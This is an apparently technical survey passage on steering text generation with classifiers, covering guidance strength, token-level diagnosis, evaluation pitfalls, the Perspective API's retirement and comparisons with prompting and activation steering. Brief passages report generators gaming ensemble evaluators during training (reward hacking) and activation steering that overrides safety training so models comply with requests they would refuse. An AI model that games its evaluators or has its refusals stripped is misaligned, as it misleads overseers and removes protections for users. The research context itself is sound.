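If the classifiers' shared error has variance 0.03 and their independent errors each have variance 0.06, averaging five classifiers reduces the error variance from 0.09 to 0.042, but no number of classifiers can reduce it below 0.03. Three toxicity classifiers trained on the same Jigsaw comments will probably all overrate the toxicity of the word "gay". *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that disagreement between classifiers can't reveal an error they all share.

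*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) used ensembles of reward models both to train a generator and to rank its drafts. Ensembles worked better than single models, especially when their members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately, but some errors remained because all the members made them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a generator on the combined score of several evaluators. In long runs the score kept improving while accuracy on maths problems fell, as it did with a single evaluator. Training gives a generator far more opportunity to exploit errors than decoding does, so ensembles may be more reliable when used to guide decoding.

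Capping scores limits the effect of any one error. When Wang and colleagues capped the reward for each token at 5 or 2, their guided answers got lower rewards but did better in GPT-4's comparisons at high guidance strengths. With the cap at 2, the reward and GPT-4's verdict no longer moved in opposite directions. They stress that a cap alone isn't enough, because scores below it still have to separate good text from bad.

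For a toxicity classifier with a negative exponent, as in Sitdikov and colleagues' main test, the equivalent is a minimum probability. If the program treats every score below 0.05 as 0.05, candidates scored 0.005 and 0.05 get the same weight. This would keep small differences in score from penalizing harmless dialect text. But it would also make the formula less sensitive to low scores, so it may let more toxic text through.

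Lowering α, the guidance strength, is the simplest remedy and works on every type of error, but it weakens correct guidance in the same proportion. It helps because raising α usually stops improving attribute accuracy before it stops harming the text. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, attribute accuracy was already high at strong settings, and without their correction, raising α further mainly made the text less fluent. They explain that decoding then selects more words that suit the attribute but to which the generator assigns low probability.

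### A token-by-token diagnosis

To choose between these remedies, a developer needs to know which token went wrong and which model caused it. The necessary numbers already exist while the program runs, so it only has to save them:

1. At every step, save each candidate's generator probability, classifier score and guided probability, as well as the chosen token.
2. Have people mark the texts that are off-topic, repetitive or otherwise bad.
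3. For each token in a marked text, divide its guided probability by its generator probability. Call this ratio the boost.
4. Find the first token with a large boost, at or before the point where the text goes wrong.
5. From that point, let the unguided generator finish the text 50 times with the chosen token and 50 times with each serious alternative. Have people or a separate classifier label the results.

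In this invented log, the attribute is joy, α is 3, and the prompt is "The funeral was".

| Chosen token | Generator | Guided | Boost | Joy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.01 | 0.59 | 59 | 0.80 |
| and | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 0.80 |
| everyone | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.82 |
| smiled | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.5 | 0.90 |

Here, guidance had an important effect only on the choice of the first word, "wonderful". The later words got small boosts because the generator was already likely to produce cheerful text after it. The next table compares the three main candidates for the first word.

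| Candidate | Generator | Joy score | Guided | Joyful among 50 unguided completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| held | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 10% |
| beautiful | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 40% |
| wonderful | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 44% |

The classifier scored "held" and "beautiful" accurately but gave "wonderful" 0.80, although only 44% of the completions following "wonderful" were joyful. With 50 completions, the true share could be from about 30% to 58%, so 0.80 is clearly too high. If the classifier had scored "wonderful" at 0.44, "beautiful" would have had a probability of 0.74 and "wonderful" only 0.20. Adding labelled completions like these to the classifier's training data would correct the error.

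If the classifier's scores match the completions but the sentence is still awkward, the classifier is fine and α is too high. If no token has a large boost, the generator would probably have written much the same text without guidance, so the developer should look at the prompt or the generator. If several classifiers guide the text, saving their scores separately shows which one caused a given boost.

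The developer has to search for suppressed words separately because they never appear among the chosen tokens. One way is to list the candidates that guidance made much less likely and look for group names, dialect words and beginnings of harmless words. To compare dialects more fairly, the developer can run the same search on pairs of prompts that differ only in dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides 17,479 tweets in African American English with standard English translations, and the first half of each version can serve as a prompt. If guidance lowers the probability of the tweet's actual next word much more often in one dialect than in the other, the classifier needs better training data before anyone raises α.

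## Judging the result and comparing it with other methods

A guided generator chooses words partly because the guiding classifier scores them highly, so a high score from the same classifier shows that the program works, but not that readers will find the text joyful, polite or harmless. Testing that requires a different classifier and people to judge at least a sample of the texts.

### Where classifiers and people disagree

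Dathathri and colleagues trained PPLM's sentiment classifier on SST-5, a set of sentences from film reviews, and measured the results with a separate classifier trained on IMDB reviews. Human raters also compared the texts in pairs and could answer that both or neither had the requested sentiment.

| Method | Right sentiment, IMDB classifier | Right sentiment, people |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided GPT-2 Medium | 52.2% | 19.3% |
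| Direct reweighting of output probabilities | 52.2% | 18.9% |
| PPLM with reranking | 78.8% | 73.7% |
| CTRL | 96.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned for positive text | 77.8% | 13.3% |

The classifier and human scores for the unguided model differ mostly because people could answer "neither", while the IMDB classifier has only two labels. With two labels, about half of all texts will match the request by chance, even though the generator never received it, so a score of 52% means no control. A judge with a neutral label would be fairer.

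The classifier and human readers disagreed more about the fine-tuned model. The classifier rated it on par with PPLM, but people found the right sentiment in only 13% of its texts. Its perplexity was 217, so many of the texts were probably odd in ways not found in the real reviews used to train the classifier.

Human ratings also have a weakness, because a method's score depends on which other method the raters compared it with. PPLM scored 61.1% against direct reweighting, 70.0% against CTRL and 84.4% against the fine-tuned model (for positive text only). Scores from different pairings are therefore not directly comparable.

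The IMDB judge was also only partly independent of the guide. Both were trained on English film reviews, so both may score a reviewer's stock phrases as positive even in a text about potatoes. Toxicity has the same problem, because toxic-bert and many of its possible judges were trained on Jigsaw's labels. Using a different network trained on the same labels leaves most of the shared errors in place. Sitdikov and colleagues chose a better judge for CAIF, a classifier trained on offensive tweets.

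### BOLT and its two classifiers

Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *BOLT*, report scores from the guiding classifier, another classifier and people for the same systems. BOLT adds a correction $b_t$ to the generator's logits $z_t$ at each position $t$ of a text with $L$ tokens:

$$z'_t = z_t + \left(1 - \frac{t}{L}\right) b_t$$

BOLT writes a complete draft, scores it with a whole-text classifier and uses the gradient to adjust the corrections. It repeats these steps until the score is high enough or it reaches a set number of rounds. The corrections get smaller later in the text because early ones already affect everything that follows. Since the classifier scores only complete drafts, BOLT avoids having to score unfinished text.

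The sentiment test used 15 prompts and 1,800 texts per system. MuCola, one of the methods compared, adjusts the vectors of all the tokens in a text at once.

| System | Guiding classifier | Other classifier | People: right sentiment | People: most fluent | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCola | 93.2% | 86.6% | 65.0% | 10.0% | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Mix and Match | 96.1% | 85.0% | 33.9% | 15.6% | 66.8 | 1.6 |
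| BOLT | 95.8% | 80.1% | 56.7% | 74.4% | 8.1 | 13.8 |

Mix and Match scored best of the three methods on the guiding classifier. On the second classifier, it scored slightly below MuCola but still above BOLT. People ranked Mix and Match last by a wide margin, so the second classifier corrected only some of the error.

A little algebra shows how large the judge's error must have been. If $s$ is the true success rate, $r$ the share of successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it accepts, the measured rate is

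$$m = s\,r + (1-s)\,f$$

For Mix and Match, $m$ is 0.85 and $s$ is an estimated 0.34, based on people's ratings. Since $r$ can't exceed 1, $f$ must be at least 0.77, compared with at least 0.54 for BOLT. Neutral texts may explain part of this, but the difference between the two systems changed the ranking. A judge's error rate on ordinary reviews therefore doesn't predict its error rate on guided text, which has to be measured for each method.

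With $r$ and $f$ from a few hundred hand-labelled outputs, a developer can correct the measured rate:

$$s = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

If $m$ is 0.80, $r$ is 0.95 and $f$ is 0.50, the true rate is about 0.67.

Using several judges helps show how much a ranking depends on the choice of judge. Lorandi and Belz scored GeDi's sentiment control with three classifiers and got 95.0%, 97.6% and 81.0%. Prior CTG, the fine-tuned GPT-2, scored between 92.3% and 92.8% with all three. GeDi ranks first with two of the judges and behind Prior CTG with the third, which comes from the paper that introduced Prior CTG. That judge also missed 27% of positive restaurant and shop reviews in a separate check, so GeDi's lower score could be due to the judge's errors rather than bias towards Prior CTG.

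Their rerun also lowered BOLT's result, from 80.1% in the original paper to 63.6%. The rerun used different prompts and judges, and the drop shows that readers can learn little about a method from a single published percentage.

### What to measure

| Property | Measurement | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute success | A classifier trained on other labels, and two or three people per text | Reporting the guide's own score |
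| Relevance to the prompt | People see the prompt and the continuation together | Assuming that fluent text is relevant |
| Fluency | People's ratings, with perplexity as a warning sign | Treating lower perplexity as better |
| Diversity | Share of distinct word pairs and triples over many texts | Comparing sets of different sizes |
| Groups and dialects | All the measures above, separately for matched prompts | Using a judge with the same bias as the guide |
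| Speed | Seconds per token at several text lengths, classifier included | Timing only short texts |

The comparison should include the unguided generator, and every method should get the same prompts, sampling settings and text length. The raters shouldn't know which method produced which text.

The sample also has to be large enough to detect the difference between methods. With the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), distinguishing a success rate of 70% from one of 80% takes about 290 texts per method, and distinguishing 70% from 75% takes about 1,250. Many published comparisons of guidance methods use too few texts to settle differences of a few percentage points.

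A large language model can do some of the rating, but it needs separate instructions for each property. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), a study of steering through hidden states, instructs its judge to rate overall quality and not to reward or penalise tone, safety or style unless they make an answer less helpful or clear. Without this instruction, a judge may rate a joyful answer as better because it is joyful, which counts the attribute twice, once as the attribute and again as quality.

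It also helps to run the judge on labelled human text first. If the judge can't distinguish polite from neutral requests written by people, its scores for generated requests are weak evidence of their politeness. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, ran this check with GPT-4o for reading level and politeness, and plotted the results next to the scores for generated text.

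People remain the safer judges for dialects and minority groups, because a biased automatic judge can hide harm done by the classifier that steers the model. Human ratings can also show when an automatic score exaggerates an improvement. In BOLT's toxicity test, the automatic probability of toxic output was 0.239 for COLD, another method, and 0.111 for BOLT, while people labelled 16.9% of COLD's texts and 15.5% of BOLT's as toxic. The two measures aren't identical, but readers would hardly have noticed a difference between the methods' outputs.

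### What perplexity rewards

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probabilities to the tokens in a text, and repeated text is especially easy to predict. Suppose the first five tokens of a 20-token text each have a probability of 0.05, and the other 15, which only repeat them, each have a probability of 0.9. The text has a perplexity of 2.3. A varied text in which every token has a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, even though most people would prefer to read it.

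For example, MuCola's average perplexity was about a sixth of Mix and Match's, but people chose its text as the most fluent even less often than Mix and Match's. One of MuCola's positive continuations of "The chicken" ends in "very, very, very, very".

Good writing contains surprising words. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of decoding methods that token probabilities vary more in human text than in text from methods that maximize the probability of the continuation. Any setting that cuts off rare words will lower perplexity, as one did for CAIF.

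The model that measures perplexity can also be too similar to one used in decoding. BOLT's objective includes a fluency term from GPT-2 Large, and its perplexity figures come from GPT-2 XL, a bigger model of the same family. People also preferred BOLT's text, so its fluency is real, but the perplexity figures alone would not have been good evidence of it.

One alternative, SLOR, subtracts the surprise that comes from rare words as such:

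$$\text{SLOR} = \frac{1}{n}\bigl(\ln p(X) - \ln p_u(X)\bigr)$$

Here $p_u(X)$ is the product of each word's frequency, ignoring context. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −4 in a text of common words and −5 in a text of rarer ones, and the averages without context are −6 and −10. The first text has the better (lower) perplexity, 55 against 148, but the second has the better (higher) SLOR, 5 against 2, because context raised the probability of its words more.

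The choice between perplexity and SLOR as a measure of fluency matters most when the comparison includes prompted models. Lorandi and Belz measured a perplexity of 1,911 for the 40-billion-parameter Falcon with a plain instruction and 99 for GeDi, where lower is better. SLOR, where higher is better, reverses the order, with 12.7 for Falcon and 11.5 for GeDi. Without the prompted models, the two measures ranked the systems for sentiment almost identically.

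Repetitive text can still get a high SLOR, so fluency scores can be misleading without a measure of diversity. In the topic test, CTRL had the lowest perplexity and the highest SLOR, but only 4% of its word pairs were distinct, compared with 62% for GeDi.

### The end of the Perspective API

Many of the toxicity results in this field come from the Perspective API, and nobody will be able to repeat them once the service shuts down. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will run until December 31, 2026, and the company won't help users move to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models.

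The scores were unstable long before the closure because Jigsaw retrained the model without offering fixed versions or a full list of changes. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) by sending old texts through the API again. When they rescored the unchanged prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset from 2020, the number with a score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

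Researchers commonly score their own new method and copy rivals' results from earlier papers. If the toxicity-scoring API has become more lenient in the meantime, this comparison unfairly favors the new method. UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, had an average worst-case toxicity of 33.2% in its paper, but when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months later, they got 23.6%. A rival that scored 28% on the newer version would have looked better than UDDIA's published result, even though UDDIA scored better on that same version.

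Rescoring the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, also changed the rankings of 24 of them on the benchmark's main toxicity measure. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

Comparisons within one paper are safer, provided the researchers scored all the texts at about the same time. Comparing results from different papers can be badly misleading. Unguided GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts in the DExperts paper but for 26% in Deng and Raffel's paper two years later. The API's retraining probably explains part of that difference, along with different sampling settings. The rates with steering, 13% for DExperts and 1.4% for Deng and Raffel's method, therefore don't show which method is better.

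Hartmann and colleagues report that the API scores only the first 501 characters, so abuse later in a long generated answer doesn't affect the score. The published documentation doesn't mention this limit. The API also scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

The scores released for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets preserve a baseline for old data, but they can't be used to score new generations. Researchers with unpublished outputs have until the end of December to score them and record the date. After that, the best options are human labels and open-weight classifiers with a fixed version. Detoxify is one such classifier, but it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Scores from OpenAI's moderation service could again shift over time, because the model behind its default name can change.

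### Guidance against prompting

The simplest alternative to guidance is to ask the model for the attribute. This barely worked with GPT-2, but it works better with instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) compared this approach with other methods on three models of about 7 billion parameters. For most tasks, they used each method to continue 50 prompts, and three crowd workers rated every text from 1 to 10. Ashok also wrote continuations by hand. The table shows the ratings for attribute success with Mistral Instruct.

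| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Sensational | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 |
| Instruction only | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 |
| Instruction and two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.04 | 7.55 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 |
| Reranking | 6.56 | 7.67 | 7.16 | 6.75 | 6.75 |

A plain instruction beat FUDGE on all five attributes, although the difference was negligible for sensational text. Its text was also slightly more fluent, and about as good as the human writer's. The comparison was reasonably fair to FUDGE, because its classifier was trained on the generator's own texts for the same kind of prompt. Air-Decoding did badly, with a lower rating for positive text than the base model without guidance.

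Ashok and Póczos didn't test guidance combined with an instruction, which is probably how a developer would use it today. Their results show that guidance is a poor substitute for an instruction, but not whether adding guidance to an instruction improves the output.

Lorandi and Belz found more mixed results. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, given an instruction but no examples, produced the right sentiment 90.7% of the time, about the same as GeDi (91.2%) and far more often than PPLM. GeDi produced the right topic 84.0% of the time, compared with 55.6% for Llama 2. GeDi's texts were also more varied. In the sentiment test, 63% of their word pairs were distinct, compared with 32% for Llama 2.

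I'd give the topic result less weight than its size suggests. All three topic judges were trained on AG News, the source of GeDi's four categories. Llama 2 could write a good paragraph about business and still be marked wrong because the paragraph doesn't resemble a news summary. The paper appeared in 2026, but its models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models follow instructions much better.

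Prompting is weakest in models without instruction tuning. An and colleagues asked the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for polite, neutral or impolite text. GPT-4o assigned the requested class to 56.7% of outputs with prompting, 68.8% with DExperts and 22.1% with GeDi. Their method reached 77.2% without any neural classifier. It uses labelled text to measure how typical each token is of each class, then adds a fixed bonus to the most typical of the generator's likely candidates. Since this lookup table beat two methods that need trained language models, it is worth trying one before fine-tuning a BERT classifier for politeness.

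### Reranking and fine-tuning

Reranking is the obvious alternative for anyone who already has a good classifier for complete texts. In PPLM's ablation, reranking roughly doubled success for sentiment but hardly helped with topics. The ratings above fit this pattern only loosely, since reranking with Mistral Instruct beat FUDGE for positive text but did clearly worse for toxicity.

Reranking is much more useful when the prompt includes an instruction to produce the attribute. If 5% of unguided drafts have the attribute, the chance that at least one of eight has it is 34%. If the instruction raises the rate to 50%, the chance is 99.6%. The classifier then has to pick the best of several good drafts, though it can still pick one that it scores too highly.

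Fine-tuning usually gives stronger control than guidance when there are enough labelled texts. Prior CTG, which trains a small set of added vectors instead of the whole model, scored highest in Lorandi and Belz's tests, with 92.6% for sentiment and 84.3% for topics. In Liu and Niehues' translation experiments, fine-tuning also controlled formality far more reliably than guidance. Fine-tuning adds little or no time per token.

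Fine-tuning requires another round of training for each new attribute, and a change of policy may require new data. It can also overshoot, as happened with the fine-tuned model that PPLM was compared with, and there is no α to lower afterwards to weaken the effect. LoRA has reduced the computing resources needed for training, so saving them is a weaker argument for guidance than it was in 2019.

### Activation steering

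Activation steering changes a generator's hidden states, as PPLM does, but without computing gradients for every token. In its common form, contrastive activation addition (CAA), the developer runs the generator on texts with and without the attribute and averages the hidden states $h$ in one layer. The difference between the averages is a fixed vector, which the program adds while writing:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}, \qquad h' = h + \gamma v$$

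The strength γ plays the same role as α. After the vector is ready, steering costs almost nothing.

In recent tests, prompting has mostly done better than activation steering. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) compares prompting with CAA and a new method that varies steering strength with the context. The scores are harmonic means in percent, averaged over nine models.

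| Target | Prompting | CAA | Context-dependent steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 99.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Informal | 41.5 | 48.1 | 15.4 |
| Serious | 98.2 | 96.5 | 97.6 |
| Humorous | 83.9 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| Complying with requests it would refuse | 8.4 | 77.7 | 90.5 |

These models write formal and serious text so easily that the choice of method makes little difference. Humour is harder for them, and prompting clearly worked best for it. The last row is the exception, because safety training makes the model less likely to follow the instruction. Steering bypassed the effect of that training, so it can also remove protections that a developer wants to keep.

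*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering equalled or beat prompting for the coarsest descriptions of a behaviour but fell well behind as the descriptions became more specific. A single vector can probably represent "positive" better than "positive about the food but disappointed by the service".

*Right Token, Right Time* reports results more favourable to steering. In its examples for emotion and toxicity, prompting alone gave no consistent shift, and steering at full strength drifted off topic. The paper's own method, which limits where steering applies, stayed on topic better. These examples were selected by the paper that proposes the method, so they are weaker evidence than the averages over nine models. The drift at full strength does match what happens with classifier guidance when α is too high.

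None of these 2026 tests includes a BERT classifier that guides decoding. They show that prompting is highly competitive with steering in general, but not by how much it would outperform a good prefix classifier.

### What a commercial service may withhold

| Method | What the developer needs | Possible if the service returns only text? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Control of the prompt | Yes |
| Reranking | Several drafts | Yes, for the price of the extra drafts |
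| Fine-tuning | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Only if the provider offers it |
| CAIF and FUDGE | Probabilities of the candidates at every step | No |
| GeDi and DExperts | The same, and a guide with matching tokens | No |
| PPLM, DIRECTOR and activation steering | Hidden states, and in some cases gradients or weights | No |

Guidance may be impractical through a service that returns the top candidates and their probabilities but doesn't let users change them. The developer can request the candidates for one token, choose among them locally and send the longer prefix back, but a 200-token answer then takes 200 requests. Guidance is therefore mainly a method for open-weight models and for the companies that run closed ones.

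### Has prompting made BERT guidance unnecessary?

For common attributes, the case for prompting instead of classifier guidance is strong. A developer who wants a cheerful or formal answer from an instruction-tuned model can ask for it in one sentence, without training, calibrating or auditing a classifier or running an extra model at each token. Ashok and Póczos found that prompting already worked better in 2024 with 7-billion-parameter models. Most guidance papers use attributes that today's models handle best, such as positive sentiment and formality.

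One reply is that a prompt has no adjustable weight for the strength of an attribute. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) lists decoding guidance and activation steering among the methods that have one, though mostly for one attribute at a time. Prompts can ask for "slightly" or "very" cheerful text, but small changes in wording can alter the result. *SENSESHIFT* (2026), which introduces a method for setting sentiment on a continuous scale, cites this sensitivity as part of its motivation.

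The experiment with Japanese for beginners is the best example of how adjustable guidance strength can be useful. Jin and colleagues found that FUDGE controlled difficulty better than every other method they tested, and that even a low strength gave the most readable text for the same generator. They used a strength of 0.8 with the learners because fluency fell sharply above 0.9. Guidance more than doubled the share of replies that learners understood compared with prompting alone, even though the generator was a large model that could follow instructions. A classifier can learn from graded texts what is simple enough for a particular learner, which is hard to put into words.

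Having private labels is a good reason to train a classifier, but a weaker reason to use it during decoding. A company may have 20,000 customer messages that its staff have labelled for tone, far more than it would want to put in a prompt. It could train a classifier on these messages and use it to rerank prompted drafts, without changing the token probabilities. Guidance is worthwhile only if good drafts are too rare or generating several takes too long.

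There is a stronger case for classifier steering with small local models, because they follow instructions less reliably, their weights are available, and some users can't send their text to an outside service. However, BERT's overhead is largest relative to a small generator. The lookup table of An and colleagues worked on a model with only 1 billion parameters, reaching 79.2% for politeness compared with 49.5% for prompting, though this model was again not instruction-tuned.

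The objection holds for attributes that a model already understands and can produce on request. It fails for at least one attribute where people tested the result, the difficulty of Japanese, although that test was small. For any other attribute, the useful experiment is to write the best prompt and compare its output at α = 0 with its output at α = 1 and 2.
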